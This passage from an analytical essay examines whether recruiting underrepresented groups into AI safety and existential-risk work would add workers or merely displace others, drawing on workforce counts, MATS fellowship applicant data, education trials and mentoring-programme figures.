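Average opinions are a poor guide to how many people would change careers, because the field needs only a tiny fraction of any group. A small difference between two groups' averages can mean a large difference in how many of their members are very keen. This example assumes that the desire to work on existential risk follows a bell curve in each group, and that only the keenest 1 in 1,000 men would take such a job. If women's average were 0.2 standard deviations lower and they needed to be just as keen, about 1 in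 2,000 women would take one.

If men and women differed by 0.2 standard deviations, an answer that 50% of men give would be given by 42% of women, which is about the smallest gender gap that the YouGov poll could have detected. So a gap that a typical poll might miss could halve or double the number of women willing to join, depending on its direction. Real attitudes may not follow a bell curve at the extremes, but the polls can't rule out large differences in willingness.

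Applications are better evidence, since applying takes effort. Women made up about 28% of applicants to the MATS fellowship in summer 2024, slightly more than their 24% share of new computer science doctorates. If the applicants came from people with that training, women were about a quarter more likely than men to apply. If they came from a pool that was half women, such as doctorate holders in all subjects, women were about 60% less likely. The first figure is probably closer to the truth, because much of the fellowship's work is technical. A lack of interest is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why women with technical training are scarce in alignment research.

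The evidence on race is thinner. People of colour made up 38% of applicants to effective altruism's main conferences in 2022, but only about a quarter of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. Interest in the movement therefore seems to extend well beyond its current members, although applying to a conference takes only an evening and may not reflect any interest in existential risk. Data on applicants' class backgrounds would be especially useful. Low motivation and a lack of money can both keep people from poor families out of the field, and applications to fully paid fellowships would help to distinguish between the two.

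## Whether new entrants add to the workforce or replace others

Premise 5, that newcomers would add effort and not just displace others, depends on what limits the size of the workforce. An extra able applicant adds a worker if employers have more posts than able applicants, but takes a post someone else would have filled if able applicants outnumber posts. AI safety is the best documented case, because people have counted its workforce, interviewed its employers and analysed applications to one of its main fellowships.

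### How many people work on AI safety

About 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to one person's count of staff at just over a hundred organisations. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same person estimated that there were 400 in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year.

The count is rough because the person who made it used an AI tool to find organisations, read their websites and guessed how much of their work concerned AI safety. Critics replied that this measures employment at AI safety organisations and misses academics who work on the subject without using the label. They also thought it undercounted Chinese institutes and safety staff at AI companies. Other errors inflate the count. The list includes Apart Research twice, and a researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 full-time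 equivalents thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. On balance, the total is probably too low.

Nobody has repeated the count in 2026. In May, a reader commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* extrapolated the trend to about 1,400 FTEs, and a professional grantmaker replied that this was probably an underestimate. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone (*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*), and that "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI (*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*). These estimates differ mostly in what they include. For many other risks, 80,000 Hours puts the number in the tens.

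A field that nearly triples in three years doesn't have a fixed number of places in the long run, but new entrants may still displace others. If donors decide how many posts to create and plenty of able people apply, the field will grow just as fast whether or not it recruits more widely.

### What limits the number of posts

In a simple model, the number of junior researchers at work is the smallest of three quantities:

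A, k × S and F ÷ c

The number of junior researchers a field can employ is the smallest of three numbers: how many able applicants it has, how many juniors its senior people can supervise, and how many salaries it can fund. Suppose there are 300 able applicants, 40 supervisors who can each take five juniors, and money for 250 salaries. The field will then employ 200 juniors. Another 100 applicants would change nothing, but each new supervisor would create five posts until the money ran out.

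In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described supervision as the main limit on hiring. Many talented juniors were trying to enter the field, but organisations had too few senior researchers to train them, even where they had money, so they hired people who needed little guidance. A few large organisations had spare capacity but couldn't use it because of internal limits on headcount. The interviews provide impressions rather than measurements, and few of them covered governance.

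Leaders of the field who attended a summit in early 2026, however, broadly agreed in their memos for it that AI safety was held back by a lack of talent, not money. If "talent" means anyone able to do the work, most able newcomers would add to the total. But one attendee wrote that attracting experienced people who could found and lead organisations was much more important than attracting juniors, which is close to what the employers told MATS. In a survey of 59 attendees that February, only 15% put technical research among the three areas most in need of significantly more resources, and advocacy and policy ranked much higher. The attendees were not a random sample of the field, and one critic thought they represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

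The two views are compatible if the scarce talent is mostly senior. In that case, a new graduate who gets a research post has probably displaced another graduate, while someone who can lead a team adds her own work and makes it possible to hire others.

Grantmaking may be an extreme case. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates that a new grantmaker on the foundation's AI teams would direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to fund dozens or hundreds of people. When a strong candidate declines an offer, the result is often "just one fewer grantmaker", because the foundation regularly hires fewer people than it planned to.

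Readers of the post were sceptical. One thought that each such job must attract at least ten qualified applicants, and that organisations which beg for applicants and then reject nearly all of them are not short of talent. A member of the foundation's staff replied that several colleagues had joined straight from university, but that the teams could take on only so many beginners before they needed more managers. So a shortage of supervision seems to be part of the problem even here.

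Displacement also varies by type of work. People who train programme managers and other non-research staff say that a research vacancy typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. They were launching a training programme, so they had an interest in saying this. If they are right, a capable woman who applies to run a fellowship is more likely to add to the workforce than an equally capable woman who applies for a junior research post. Women in the EA Survey favoured non-research work more than men did, so some of the people missing from the field may be suited to the jobs with the least displacement.

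### Where senior people come from

A fast-growing field will always be short of experienced people. If it grows by 40% a year and nobody leaves, fewer than one in five of its workers will have been there for five years. So the shortage of mentors doesn't by itself show that the field recruited badly.

Past recruitment does affect it, though. Suppose 100 more graduates had entered AI safety in 2018, half of them were still in the field in 2026, and a fifth of those had become mentors. The field would now have 50 more workers, including ten mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so at that ratio, ten more mentors could take 12 more fellows per cohort. Someone who would only displace another entrant today might have added to the workforce by joining in 2018.

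This argument has two weaknesses. First, the field had even fewer senior people in 2018 to supervise those 100 graduates. Second, 100 more men from Oxford would have produced just as many mentors. Underrepresentation explains today's shortage only if the field could have found extra people most easily in the underrepresented groups. That is plausible if the field had already approached most of the likely recruits in its usual places, but nobody has shown that AI safety had done so.

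Organisations can also find senior people faster by hiring from other fields, for example scientists who missed out on tenure because they lacked childcare. But according to the MATS interviews, employers trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a respected colleague, more than publications or credentials. A researcher from São Paulo who has never met anyone in AI safety will find such a recommendation hard to get. So the shortage of mentors makes employers cautious, and cautious employers favour people with contacts, shutting out some who could have become mentors themselves.

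### Who applies to MATS and who passes

The best data on selection come from MATS's applications. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives how many men, women and non-binary people applied to its seventh to tenth cohorts and how many passed the mentors' bar, meaning mentors judged them good enough. The tenth cohort took place in summer 2026. The last column of the table compares these numbers with the totals in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

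| Cohort | Women's share of applicants | Women who passed | Men who passed | Applications missing from the gender data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| 8 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% | 42% |
| 9 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 46% |
| 10 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 38% |
| All four | 29% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 41% |

Both works belong to MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It lists no author or publisher, but someone at MATS, or working for it, presumably produced it, because it uses anonymised internal records and recommends changes to the next selection round. The counts in its tables are a better guide than its written summaries, which are not always reliable. One summary describes the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing, although the figures beside it fall from 44% to 35%.

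Women's share of applicants whose gender is known rose in every cohort, and the overall increase is too large to be due to chance. The rise may have been less steady than it looks, because women already made up about 28% of applicants in summer 2024, just before the seventh cohort.

Over the four cohorts, 77 of 989 women and 194 of 2,376 men passed. The gap of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a true pass rate for women anywhere from 2.4 points below men's to 1.6 points above it.

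Most of the gap between men and women arises before anyone reads an application. In cohort 10, 76 men and 30 women passed, a difference of 46. If as many women as men had applied, and women had still passed at their rate of 7.0%, the difference would have been 12. Unequal numbers of applicants therefore account for about three-quarters of the gap, and the rest is within the range of chance.

Some of the gap among applicants arises much earlier, since women earn 24% of new computer science doctorates. But that share is the wrong baseline for MATS's policy and strategy tracks, and MATS doesn't publish women's share of applicants to each track.

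Similar pass rates also don't prove that the selection was fair. If discouragement meant that only very strong women applied, fair assessors would pass women more often than men, and equal rates would suggest bias. Cohort 10 was the first with a centralised and partly blinded review. The gender gap in pass rates didn't change dramatically, which is mild evidence that reviewers had not been very biased before.

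The missing data are a more serious problem. Mentors ranked 189 applicants in cohort 10, but only 107 people in the gender data passed. If ranking and passing mean the same thing, nobody outside MATS knows the gender of the other 82. Suppose 31% of the applicants with no recorded gender were women, and these women passed at half the men's rate. The cohort's overall pass rates would then be about 6.5% for women and 9.6% for men. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

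The analysis also has smaller limitations. For cohorts 7 and 8, the analysts had to use other records to infer who passed. About 26% of applicants to cohort 10 had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so the pooled totals count some people more than once. The data on race are too sparse for firm conclusions, particularly in cohort 9, where many applicants have no recorded race.

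### More applicants for the same places

Cohort 10 also shows how displacement works. In that cohort, 430 women and 918 men are known to have applied. If 918 women had applied and 7.0% had passed, 64 women would have passed instead of 30, about 34 more. Allowing for applicants whose gender is missing, the increase might be nearer 55.

But MATS was already turning away people who had passed. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that mentors ranked 189 of 2,203 applicants. Of those 189, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people mentors can rank.

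With 34 more women, 223 people would have met the bar. If MATS still made 126 offers, and the additional women were as likely as anyone else who met the bar to get one, about 19 of them would have got in instead of 19 other people, leaving the cohort with more women but the same number of fellows.

This assumes that the number of places doesn't respond to the number of good applicants. That is fair for a single cohort, but less so over several years. In autumn 2026 MATS began running three fellowships a year instead of two to expand, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. A long waiting list might help persuade mentors and donors to support more places. If so, some of the 34 would eventually be additional. But places have grown more slowly than applications. MATS accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, and made offers to 5.7% in summer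 2026.

Many AI safety fellowships reportedly accept fewer people than they have room for, apparently because too few applicants meet their standards. A woman who meets those standards and applies to one of them probably adds to the workforce rather than replacing someone else.

The effect on the field as a whole also depends on what people do when they don't get a place. Suppose a woman takes a place that would have gone to a man. Let d be the share of a full-time job that he gives to AI safety anyway, and u the share that she would have given without the fellowship. The field then gains

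(1 + d) − (1 + u) = d − u

If the man gets a half-time research grant (d = 0.5) and the woman would otherwise have volunteered one day a week (u = 0.2), the field gains 0.3 FTE. If he gives up and she would have found another way to contribute, the field loses effort.

No one has measured d or u, but alumni surveys give hints. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a survey. At the time, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 30% would have attended without any stipend. People this committed might well have found a way to contribute if MATS had rejected them. But 78% said their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to.

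In a 2025 survey reported by MATS, 32 alumni said the program had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 said it had given them professional connections, and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. Better skills can increase what the whole field achieves, but a stronger résumé or a reference mostly helps a fellow get a job ahead of someone else. It may also persuade a cautious employer to fill a post that would have stayed empty. Counting how many fellows from underrepresented groups later find jobs would therefore overstate how much the workforce has grown.

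### The cost in ability when places are fixed

Even complete displacement has a cost if a barrier keeps out able people, because the people hired instead will be slightly worse at the job. Suppose a million people would take one of 1,000 posts, their ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and employers can identify the best 1,000. The mean ability of those hired, in standard deviations above the average of the pool, is

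φ(z) ÷ p

where p is the fraction of the pool hired, z is the ability of the weakest person hired and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. Hiring 1,000 from a million gives p = 0.001, z = 3.09 and a mean of 3.37. If a barrier keeps out 300,000 people whose abilities are spread in the same way as everyone else's, employers must choose from 700,000. Then p = 0.00143, z = 2.98 and the mean is 3.27, or about 0.1 standard deviations lower.

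The loss is small because 700 of the best 1,000 people get jobs in either case. The other 300, with a mean ability of 3.37, give way to people who were just below the old cut-off and average 3.03. But the result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fall in mean ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 30% of the pool excluded, 1,000 posts | 0.10 |
| 50% excluded | 0.20 |
| 95% excluded | 0.95 |
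| 30% excluded, 100,000 posts | 0.18 |
| 30% excluded, with a mean 0.5 lower because of worse schooling | 0.02 |
| 30% excluded, and employers judge ability poorly | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The 95% case roughly describes a field that recruits only in the United States and Britain. The real field also hires people from elsewhere, and skills and interest are not spread evenly across the world, so the figure is more an upper limit than an estimate. It still suggests that the field could lose far more ability by excluding people based on geography than by excluding any one group within a rich country.

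The last row accounts for employers' errors in judging ability. If their judgements are only loosely related to true ability, they will miss many of the best people anyway, so a larger pool helps less. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. Multiplying the original loss of 0.1 by the corresponding correlations, which are between 0.28 and 0.58, gives the range in the table. The true loss may be larger, because mentors rate only the people MATS admitted, and applications probably distinguish those people from rejected applicants better than they distinguish them from each other.

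A tenth of a standard deviation can still mean a sizable loss of output, because in some kinds of research a few people produce most of the important results. If each standard deviation of ability multiplies a person's output by 2.7, excluding 30% of the pool lowers total output by about 9%, as though 90 of the 1,000 researchers had left. Total hours worked are the same with or without the exclusion, so the loss is in the quality of the work rather than the amount of labor.

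### Unpaid work and work outside the field's organisations

New entrants displace others only when places are limited, and much of the work on existential risk has no such limit. If a nurse spends five hours a week campaigning for stricter rules on AI, nobody else loses a chance to campaign. Eight volunteers like her do the equivalent of one full-time job at 40 hours a week, which counts of paid staff omit. Volunteers still take up some of an organiser's time, so beyond some point they too compete for supervision.

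Unpaid work is therefore the clearest way for wider participation to increase effort, but it also depends most on people having time and money to spare. The 30% of MATS alumni who would have come without a stipend could presumably have supported themselves for the duration. A programme that relied on such people could afford more places, but would exclude anyone who needed the income.

Academics can also add to the total without replacing others in the field, since universities pay them and most can choose what to study. They may now produce more AI safety research than dedicated organisations do. One classification of papers at the three largest machine learning conferences counted 999 on AI safety so far in 2026, up from 101 in the whole of 2023. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. An AI model sorted the papers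 by title and abstract using a broad definition of safety, so many may have little to do with existential risk.

If most of the growth comes from outside the dedicated safety organisations, their limited places restrict the total amount of work less than MATS's data suggest. Machine learning departments have many more researchers than the safety organisations, and if 1% of them took up safety research, the amount of work would increase without anyone creating a post. But women are underrepresented in these departments too, so persuading a random selection of their researchers to do so would not make the field much more representative.

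Some government posts are open only to the country's citizens, so a Kenyan official who takes up pandemic preparedness in Nairobi does not displace a British candidate in London. She might displace another Kenyan, but if nobody in her ministry was working on the problem before, her work probably adds to the total effort.

### How AI agents change the value of another researcher

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are changing which people the field needs. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS in late 2025 that how they worked had completely changed within three years. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than juniors, because they noticed when code was badly designed and could explain how to fix it. Juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical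 work within two to five years, and more people who could judge well what to research and work with others.

If they are right, a newcomer's value depends increasingly on her experience. A senior researcher who can direct agents to do the work of five people adds much more than she would have in 2022. A graduate whose main skill is running experiments may add little, even if she displaces nobody, because an agent could have run them. Manpower, counted in human hours, then becomes a poorer measure of how much research gets done.

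Agents could ease the shortage of supervisors by taking over routine work, which would give senior researchers time to supervise more juniors. They could also make the shortage worse if senior researchers decide that agents are easier to supervise than graduates. The interviews point more towards the second outcome, but they are a year old, and agents have become far more capable since.

Money may also become a tighter limit. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. If computing takes a growing share of the cost of each researcher, the same donations will pay for fewer people, and new entrants will displace others more often unless donors give more.

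Jobs that consist of persuading people and negotiating with them are less exposed to automation. A government is unlikely to let an AI agent negotiate a treaty on engineered viruses, and a local official's knowledge of how her own ministry works is hard to replace. An additional person could therefore remain valuable for longer in these jobs than in technical research.

Less demand for juniors would most affect the groups that have only recently begun to arrive, including women, judging by MATS's applications and the EA Survey. If organisations mostly keep their senior staff and stop training beginners, the make-up of the field will stay close to that of the people it recruited years ago. The effect on the amount of work is harder to predict. Training a graduate for five years is worthwhile only if human researchers still matter by then, and many employees of leading AI companies expect AI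 to take over AI research entirely within a year or two, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

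## What happens when recruitment is widened

If someone removes a barrier and able people then take up the work, premises 2, 3 and 4 must have been true of them: they could do the work, they wanted to, and something removable had kept them out. A randomised trial can therefore test several premises at once, and can also bear on premise 5 if the researchers find out what the newcomers would otherwise have done. Nobody appears to have run such a trial on recruitment to existential risk work, but economists have run several in education.

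### Female scientists in French classrooms

Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, studied a programme in which women scientists spend an hour with a school class talking about their careers. In the 2015–16 school year, 56 women took part at 98 high schools in the Paris region, and the researchers randomly chose half of the participating classes to get a visit. The 19,451 students were either in grade 10, when French pupils choose a track, or in the science track of grade 12, when they apply to university.

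In grade 10 the visits had no detectable effect on whether girls chose the science track. In grade 12 they changed what girls went on to study:

| Where grade 12 girls were the next year | Without a visit | Change due to a visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated STEM (maths, physics, computing, engineering) | 16.6% | +3.4 |
| Female-dominated STEM (earth and life sciences) | 12.3% | −1.5 |
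| Other subjects | 50.7% | −3.1 |
| Not in higher education | 20.6% | +1.1 |

Only the rise in male-dominated STEM and the fall in other subjects are statistically significant. The two kinds of STEM combined show a rise of 2.0 percentage points from 28.9%, which could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of almost 5 points. The visits clearly moved girls into male-dominated STEM, but it is less clear that they increased the number of girls studying STEM overall.

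For existential risk, it matters which subjects the girls would otherwise have studied. The share taking non-selective courses in earth and life sciences fell by 2.2 percentage points, and those courses can lead to work on pandemics. A visit that leads a girl to switch from biology to computer science may help AI safety but hurt biosecurity.

The girls who responded were good at mathematics. Among girls above the median in the final maths exam, enrolment in selective STEM programmes rose by 6.5 percentage points from 19%, while those below it hardly changed their choices. This supports premise 2, because the visits brought in girls who were well prepared for the work. Students' more positive views of science jobs showed no sign of fading in surveys up to six months later, but Breda and colleagues recorded enrolment only in the following year, so we don't know how many of the girls finished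 their degrees.

The effect also depended on who visited and what they talked about. Women who worked as scientists at L'Oréal, the cosmetics company whose foundation runs the programme, raised girls' enrolment in selective STEM by 5.4 percentage points. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had no discernible effect. Both groups corrected the belief that boys are naturally better at maths, but the company scientists did more to make the jobs look attractive. The visits also made boys and girls more likely to agree that women don't really like science, perhaps because they had just learned how few women work in it. An AI safety fellowship that opens its advertisement with the shortage of women in the field might therefore do worse than one that describes an interesting job.

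### Two alumnae at a university in Dallas

A smaller trial found a larger effect. In *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, Porter and Serra randomly picked 4 of the 10 introductory economics classes at Southern Methodist University in spring 2016. Two women who had majored in economics there each visited the chosen classes for 15 minutes. One had worked for a charity in Nicaragua and a toy company in Honduras, and the other was a marketing director. Two female students had selected the visitors from a list of alumni, mainly for their careers and charisma.

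The visits raised the share of women who majored in economics by 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 9%. The increase was still visible in the university records that the economists obtained in January 2019. The women who switched seem to have come from the humanities, since the shares of women majoring in STEM, business and finance did not fall. They did as well as other women on the department's standard exam for the next course. Men's choices didn't change.

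With only ten classes, however, the two groups could easily differ by chance. Women were 38% of students in the visited classes and 51% in the others, and the women in the visited classes had slightly lower grades. To adjust for this, Porter and Serra compared each group with the same classes a year earlier, which helps but cannot account for every difference. The true effect may well be smaller than 8 points.

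The study also offers weak evidence that the women recruited by the visits displaced other students. The economics department decides how many intermediate classes to offer, regardless of demand. By a rough calculation, the visits led about 14 more women to take the intermediate course within a year, but the total number of students taking it fell from 328 the year before to 304. If the classes were full, each of those women took a seat that another student would have had, so the visits did not increase the number of people studying economics.

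### A letter promising free tuition

A third trial concerned class. For *Closing the Gap* (2021), Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues worked with the University of Michigan, whose main campus in Ann Arbor is the most selective in the state. They used school records to find pupils with high marks who qualified for subsidised meals. In a randomly chosen half of the schools, those pupils got a letter guaranteeing four years of free tuition if the university admitted them. Almost all of them would have qualified for free tuition anyway, so the letter only told them this before they applied and spared them the usual financial aid forms.

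The share of pupils who applied to the university rose from 26% to 68%, and the share who enrolled at highly selective colleges rose from 12% to 27%. Each mailing cost less than $10, according to Route Fifty (2018), a news site for local government. Dynarski and colleagues also reported that about a quarter of the increase in enrolment came from pupils who would not otherwise have gone to college.

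*Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) overturns that last result. It followed the same 3,910 students with corrected records and found that 90% of each group had gone to college. The letter increased enrolment at the University of Michigan's three campuses by 21 percentage points, made up of 17 points from students who would otherwise have gone to less selective four-year colleges and 4 from students who would otherwise have gone to two-year community colleges. After six years, 63% of each group had a bachelor's degree, and about a quarter of each group had one in a STEM subject. The students who got the letter were more likely to finish within four years and much more likely to have a degree from a highly selective college (26% compared with 14%).

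The size of the effect therefore depends on which outcome is measured. Applications rose by 42 points and enrolment in Ann Arbor by 15, but the number of graduates did not rise. A fellowship that judges its outreach by the number of applications could likewise overestimate its effect on later outcomes.

A move between colleges could still matter for existential risk, because the effective altruism movement recruits more at highly ranked universities. A letter like Michigan's would bring more students from poor families to universities where recruiters already look. Recruiters could achieve much the same by visiting the colleges these students attend now.

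*The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial, from 2019, that compared an unconditional promise of free tuition with one that required proof of need. The unconditional promise raised enrolment by 9 points, compared with 15 in the original experiment, and the conditional one did not raise it at all. Dynarski attributes the smaller effect to poorer families having learned more about financial aid in the meantime (The Hechinger Report, *Study finds guaranteed free tuition lures low income students*). By analogy, a conference that books and pays for flights in advance may attract more people from poor families than one that refunds them afterwards if they can document their need. A travel grant will also have less effect where people already know about it.

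More intensive help can change how many students earn degrees, as well as where they study. Burland and colleagues cite a trial of college advising that raised the share of students with a degree after six years by 7.6 percentage points. They also cite a 2026 study by Cohodes, Ho and Robles, in which a STEM summer programme greatly increased the number of STEM degrees but left the total number of degrees after six years unchanged. For a small field that needs people with technical training, it may be enough that more students choose STEM subjects.

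### How people first hear of effective altruism

In all these trials, the researchers chose whom to reach. Organisations that work on existential risk mostly recruit people who have already found them, and how people find them affects who comes.

The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents where they first heard of effective altruism. The most common answers were a personal contact (17.9%) and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (15.8%). About 45% of the cases that the survey's organisers could examine involved no deliberate outreach.

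Recruitment through friends can reproduce a group's make-up without anyone intending it. About 7% of respondents live in low- and middle-income countries. Suppose every member brings in one friend, and 99% of people's friends live in the same kind of country as they do, rich or poor. The share of newcomers from low- and middle-income countries would be

0.07 × 0.99 + 0.93 × 0.01 ≈ 7.9%

The movement would double in size, but its geographic makeup would hardly change. Its class makeup would probably change little too, since people make many of their friends at university.

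Gender is different because nearly every man knows plenty of women. Among the men and women in the survey, about 28% are women. If 70% of people's friends share their gender, women would make up 0.28 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.3, or about 41%, of the friends whom members bring in. The survey results are close to this. The last column of the table is approximate because it combines the published percentages with the numbers of men and women in the survey.

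| Where people first heard of effective altruism | Men | Women | Women's share of the men and women who came this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 15.2% | 25.5% | 39% |
| Local or university group | 7.2% | 11.4% | 38% |
| 80,000 Hours | 14.3% | 19.5% | 34% |
| Podcast | 8.3% | 4.4% | 17% |
| LessWrong, a discussion site | 7.7% | 3.6% | 15% |
| Astral Codex Ten, a blog | 9.9% | 3.4% | 12% |

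So recruitment through friends doesn't explain why the movement has so few women. The most male-dominated routes are blogs, podcasts and discussion sites, whose audiences are presumably mostly men already. Race follows a similar pattern. By the same calculation, people who aren't white make up roughly 36% of those who came through 80,000 Hours and 10% of those who came through podcasts.

These figures cover only people who stayed long enough to answer a survey. 80,000 Hours also advertised the survey to its own readers, and without the respondents it sent, its share of first contacts falls from 15.8% to 11.5%. Friends may also matter more after the first contact. Of highly engaged respondents, 61% said that personal contact with other members was important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. Some of this difference arises because deeply involved people meet more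 members. But employers in AI safety rely heavily on recommendations from people they know, so a newcomer who found the movement through a website and has no friends in it may struggle to go further.

### Mentoring for people without contacts

Magnify Mentoring tries to supply those contacts by matching each participant with a more experienced volunteer. The two typically meet once a month for six months. The program began in 2019 as WANBAM, for women, non-binary people and trans people interested in effective altruism, and it now also runs rounds for people from poorer countries, low-income households and underrepresented ethnic groups.

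*WANBAM* (KMF, 2021) is a mentoring organisation's review of its own first two years. More than 300 people had received mentoring, and around 40% of them were people of colour. Two mentees won early-career funding from Open Philanthropy, one went on to work with her mentor on a longtermist project, and several got jobs at effective altruist organisations. Another won a grant for a master's degree on longtermist questions and put her chance of dropping out without the money at 70%. Her estimate is the closest the review comes to showing what would have happened without the mentoring, but it concerns the effect of the grant, which she might have won without a mentor.

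The figures for 2024–25 are more systematic. *Magnify Mentoring* (KMF, 2025) reported 203 mentees from 51 countries and 210 mentors from 39. Survey respondents reported 24 changes of career plan and 10 cases in which the programme sped up existing plans. Mentees rated the programme 8.87 out of 10 on average.

If everyone who didn't answer the survey kept their old plans, about 12% (24 of 203) changed theirs, which would be a good result for half a dozen conversations. But people apply for a mentor when they are already thinking about changing careers, and some would have changed anyway. The report mentions no comparison group, such as applicants the programme had no room for, and doesn't state how many of the 24 turned to existential risk. In one earlier round, two-thirds of mentees were interested in emerging technologies, about half in international development and a third in campaigning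 for animals. People could choose several interests, so these figures don't show what they ended up working on.

### Paid fellowships

A stipend removes a barrier more directly, since people who need an income can then take part. For its 12-week programme in summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing. The fellowship is open to everyone, so it shows how pay can widen access but not what a programme aimed at particular groups would achieve.

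MATS received 123 responses to its 2025 alumni survey. According to its table, at least 90% of respondents in most cohorts reported working for an AI safety organisation. The commentary under the table gives a lower range of 50% to 80% or more. Either figure would be high, but successful alumni are the most likely to answer such a survey, and it did not include anyone MATS had rejected.

MATS could usefully compare the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with the 126 who got offers. If half of those on the list would end up in the field regardless, the comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 22 percentage points or more. The people with offers were mostly ranked higher, though, so part of any difference would reflect ability. Drawing lots among the applicants closest to the cut-off would solve this, but the sample would be smaller and a few fellows might be slightly weaker.

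Small programmes have more difficulty showing that they work. A fellowship for women, or for people in Nairobi or São Paulo, might have 20 places. Even if its fellows were compared with 20 similar people, the comparison would reliably detect an effect only if the fellowship raised the share working in the field from something like 20% to 60%. The fellowship could be well worth running even if a single cohort could never prove it.

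### Whether it is worth the cost

Targeted programmes use money and attention that might reduce more risk elsewhere. WANBAM had raised $182,000 by September 2021, or about $600 for each person mentored. Suppose that mentoring raises the share of people who go on to work on existential risk from 5% to 7.5%, which is only a guess. Each extra worker would cost $600 ÷ 0.025, or $24,000. If half of them displaced somebody else, the cost would be $48,000 for each worker the field gained. That is less than most professionals earn in a year, and a recruit may stay for decades.

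Mentors' time is probably the scarcer resource. Six meetings of 30 to 90 minutes take three to nine hours, so mentoring 300 people takes roughly 1,800 hours, or about one full-time year of work by experienced people. KMF listed this use of mentors' time as a risk in 2021, along with the possibility that a mentor would steer someone talented towards a less useful career. Only some of the time is taken from existential risk work, because the mentors have many different professions. A single extra recruit who stayed for several years would make up for it, unless an hour of a mentor's time is worth many times an hour of a beginner's.

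Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate effectively, says in *Magnify Mentoring* that it considers the programme's approach reasonably promising but has no further information about its cost-effectiveness. Donors therefore have to rely on guesses like the 2.5-point effect above. If the true effect were half a point, each extra worker would cost $120,000 before accounting for any displacement.

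A related objection is that the recruits leave work that is just as useful. Whether this is true depends on their previous work and on whether one counts only existential risk work or all useful work. A programmer who leaves a job in advertising to work on AI safety adds all her hours to existential risk work, and the only loss is her work in advertising. A malaria researcher who makes the same move adds just as many hours, but the loss elsewhere may be serious. If a recruit comes from pandemic prevention, total effort on existential risk doesn't change. Recruiters can reduce the problem by looking for people in ordinary commercial jobs, or students who haven't chosen a career, instead of advertising mainly to people who already work for good causes.

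Comparing a targeted programme with doing nothing also overstates its value, because the same $600 could pay for more outreach at Oxford. Spending it in Lagos adds more manpower only if the next likely recruit is easier to find there. That is plausible where nobody has recruited before, but uncertain, because a place with no employers in the field also offers recruits fewer jobs afterwards.

### A direct test

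A randomised trial could settle much of this. The organisers would list eligible people from groups the field rarely reaches who have shown some interest, for example by signing up for an online course on catastrophic risks. They would pick half at random and offer them a mentor, a paid introductory fellowship and guaranteed travel costs. Three years later, they would ask everyone on the list how many hours they worked in a typical week on tasks specified in advance, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities or planning for pandemics. The comparison has to include people who turned the offer down, because those who accept are keener from the start.

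The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share working in the field without the offer and p₂ is the share with it. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the offer has no effect (5% significance), and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size (80% power). If the offer raises the share from 5% to 7.5%, then

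n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0694) ÷ 0.000625 ≈ 1,470

so the trial needs about 2,940 people in all. Other effects need very different numbers:

| Share working in the field without the offer | Share with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 5% | 6.25% | 5,330 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |

The top row is closer to what we would expect for students in general, hardly any of whom go on to work on existential risk. This is why the trial should start with people who have shown some interest. The second row assumes that only half of those offered a place accept it and that the offer has no effect on the rest. This halves the average effect, so the trial needs almost four times as many people.

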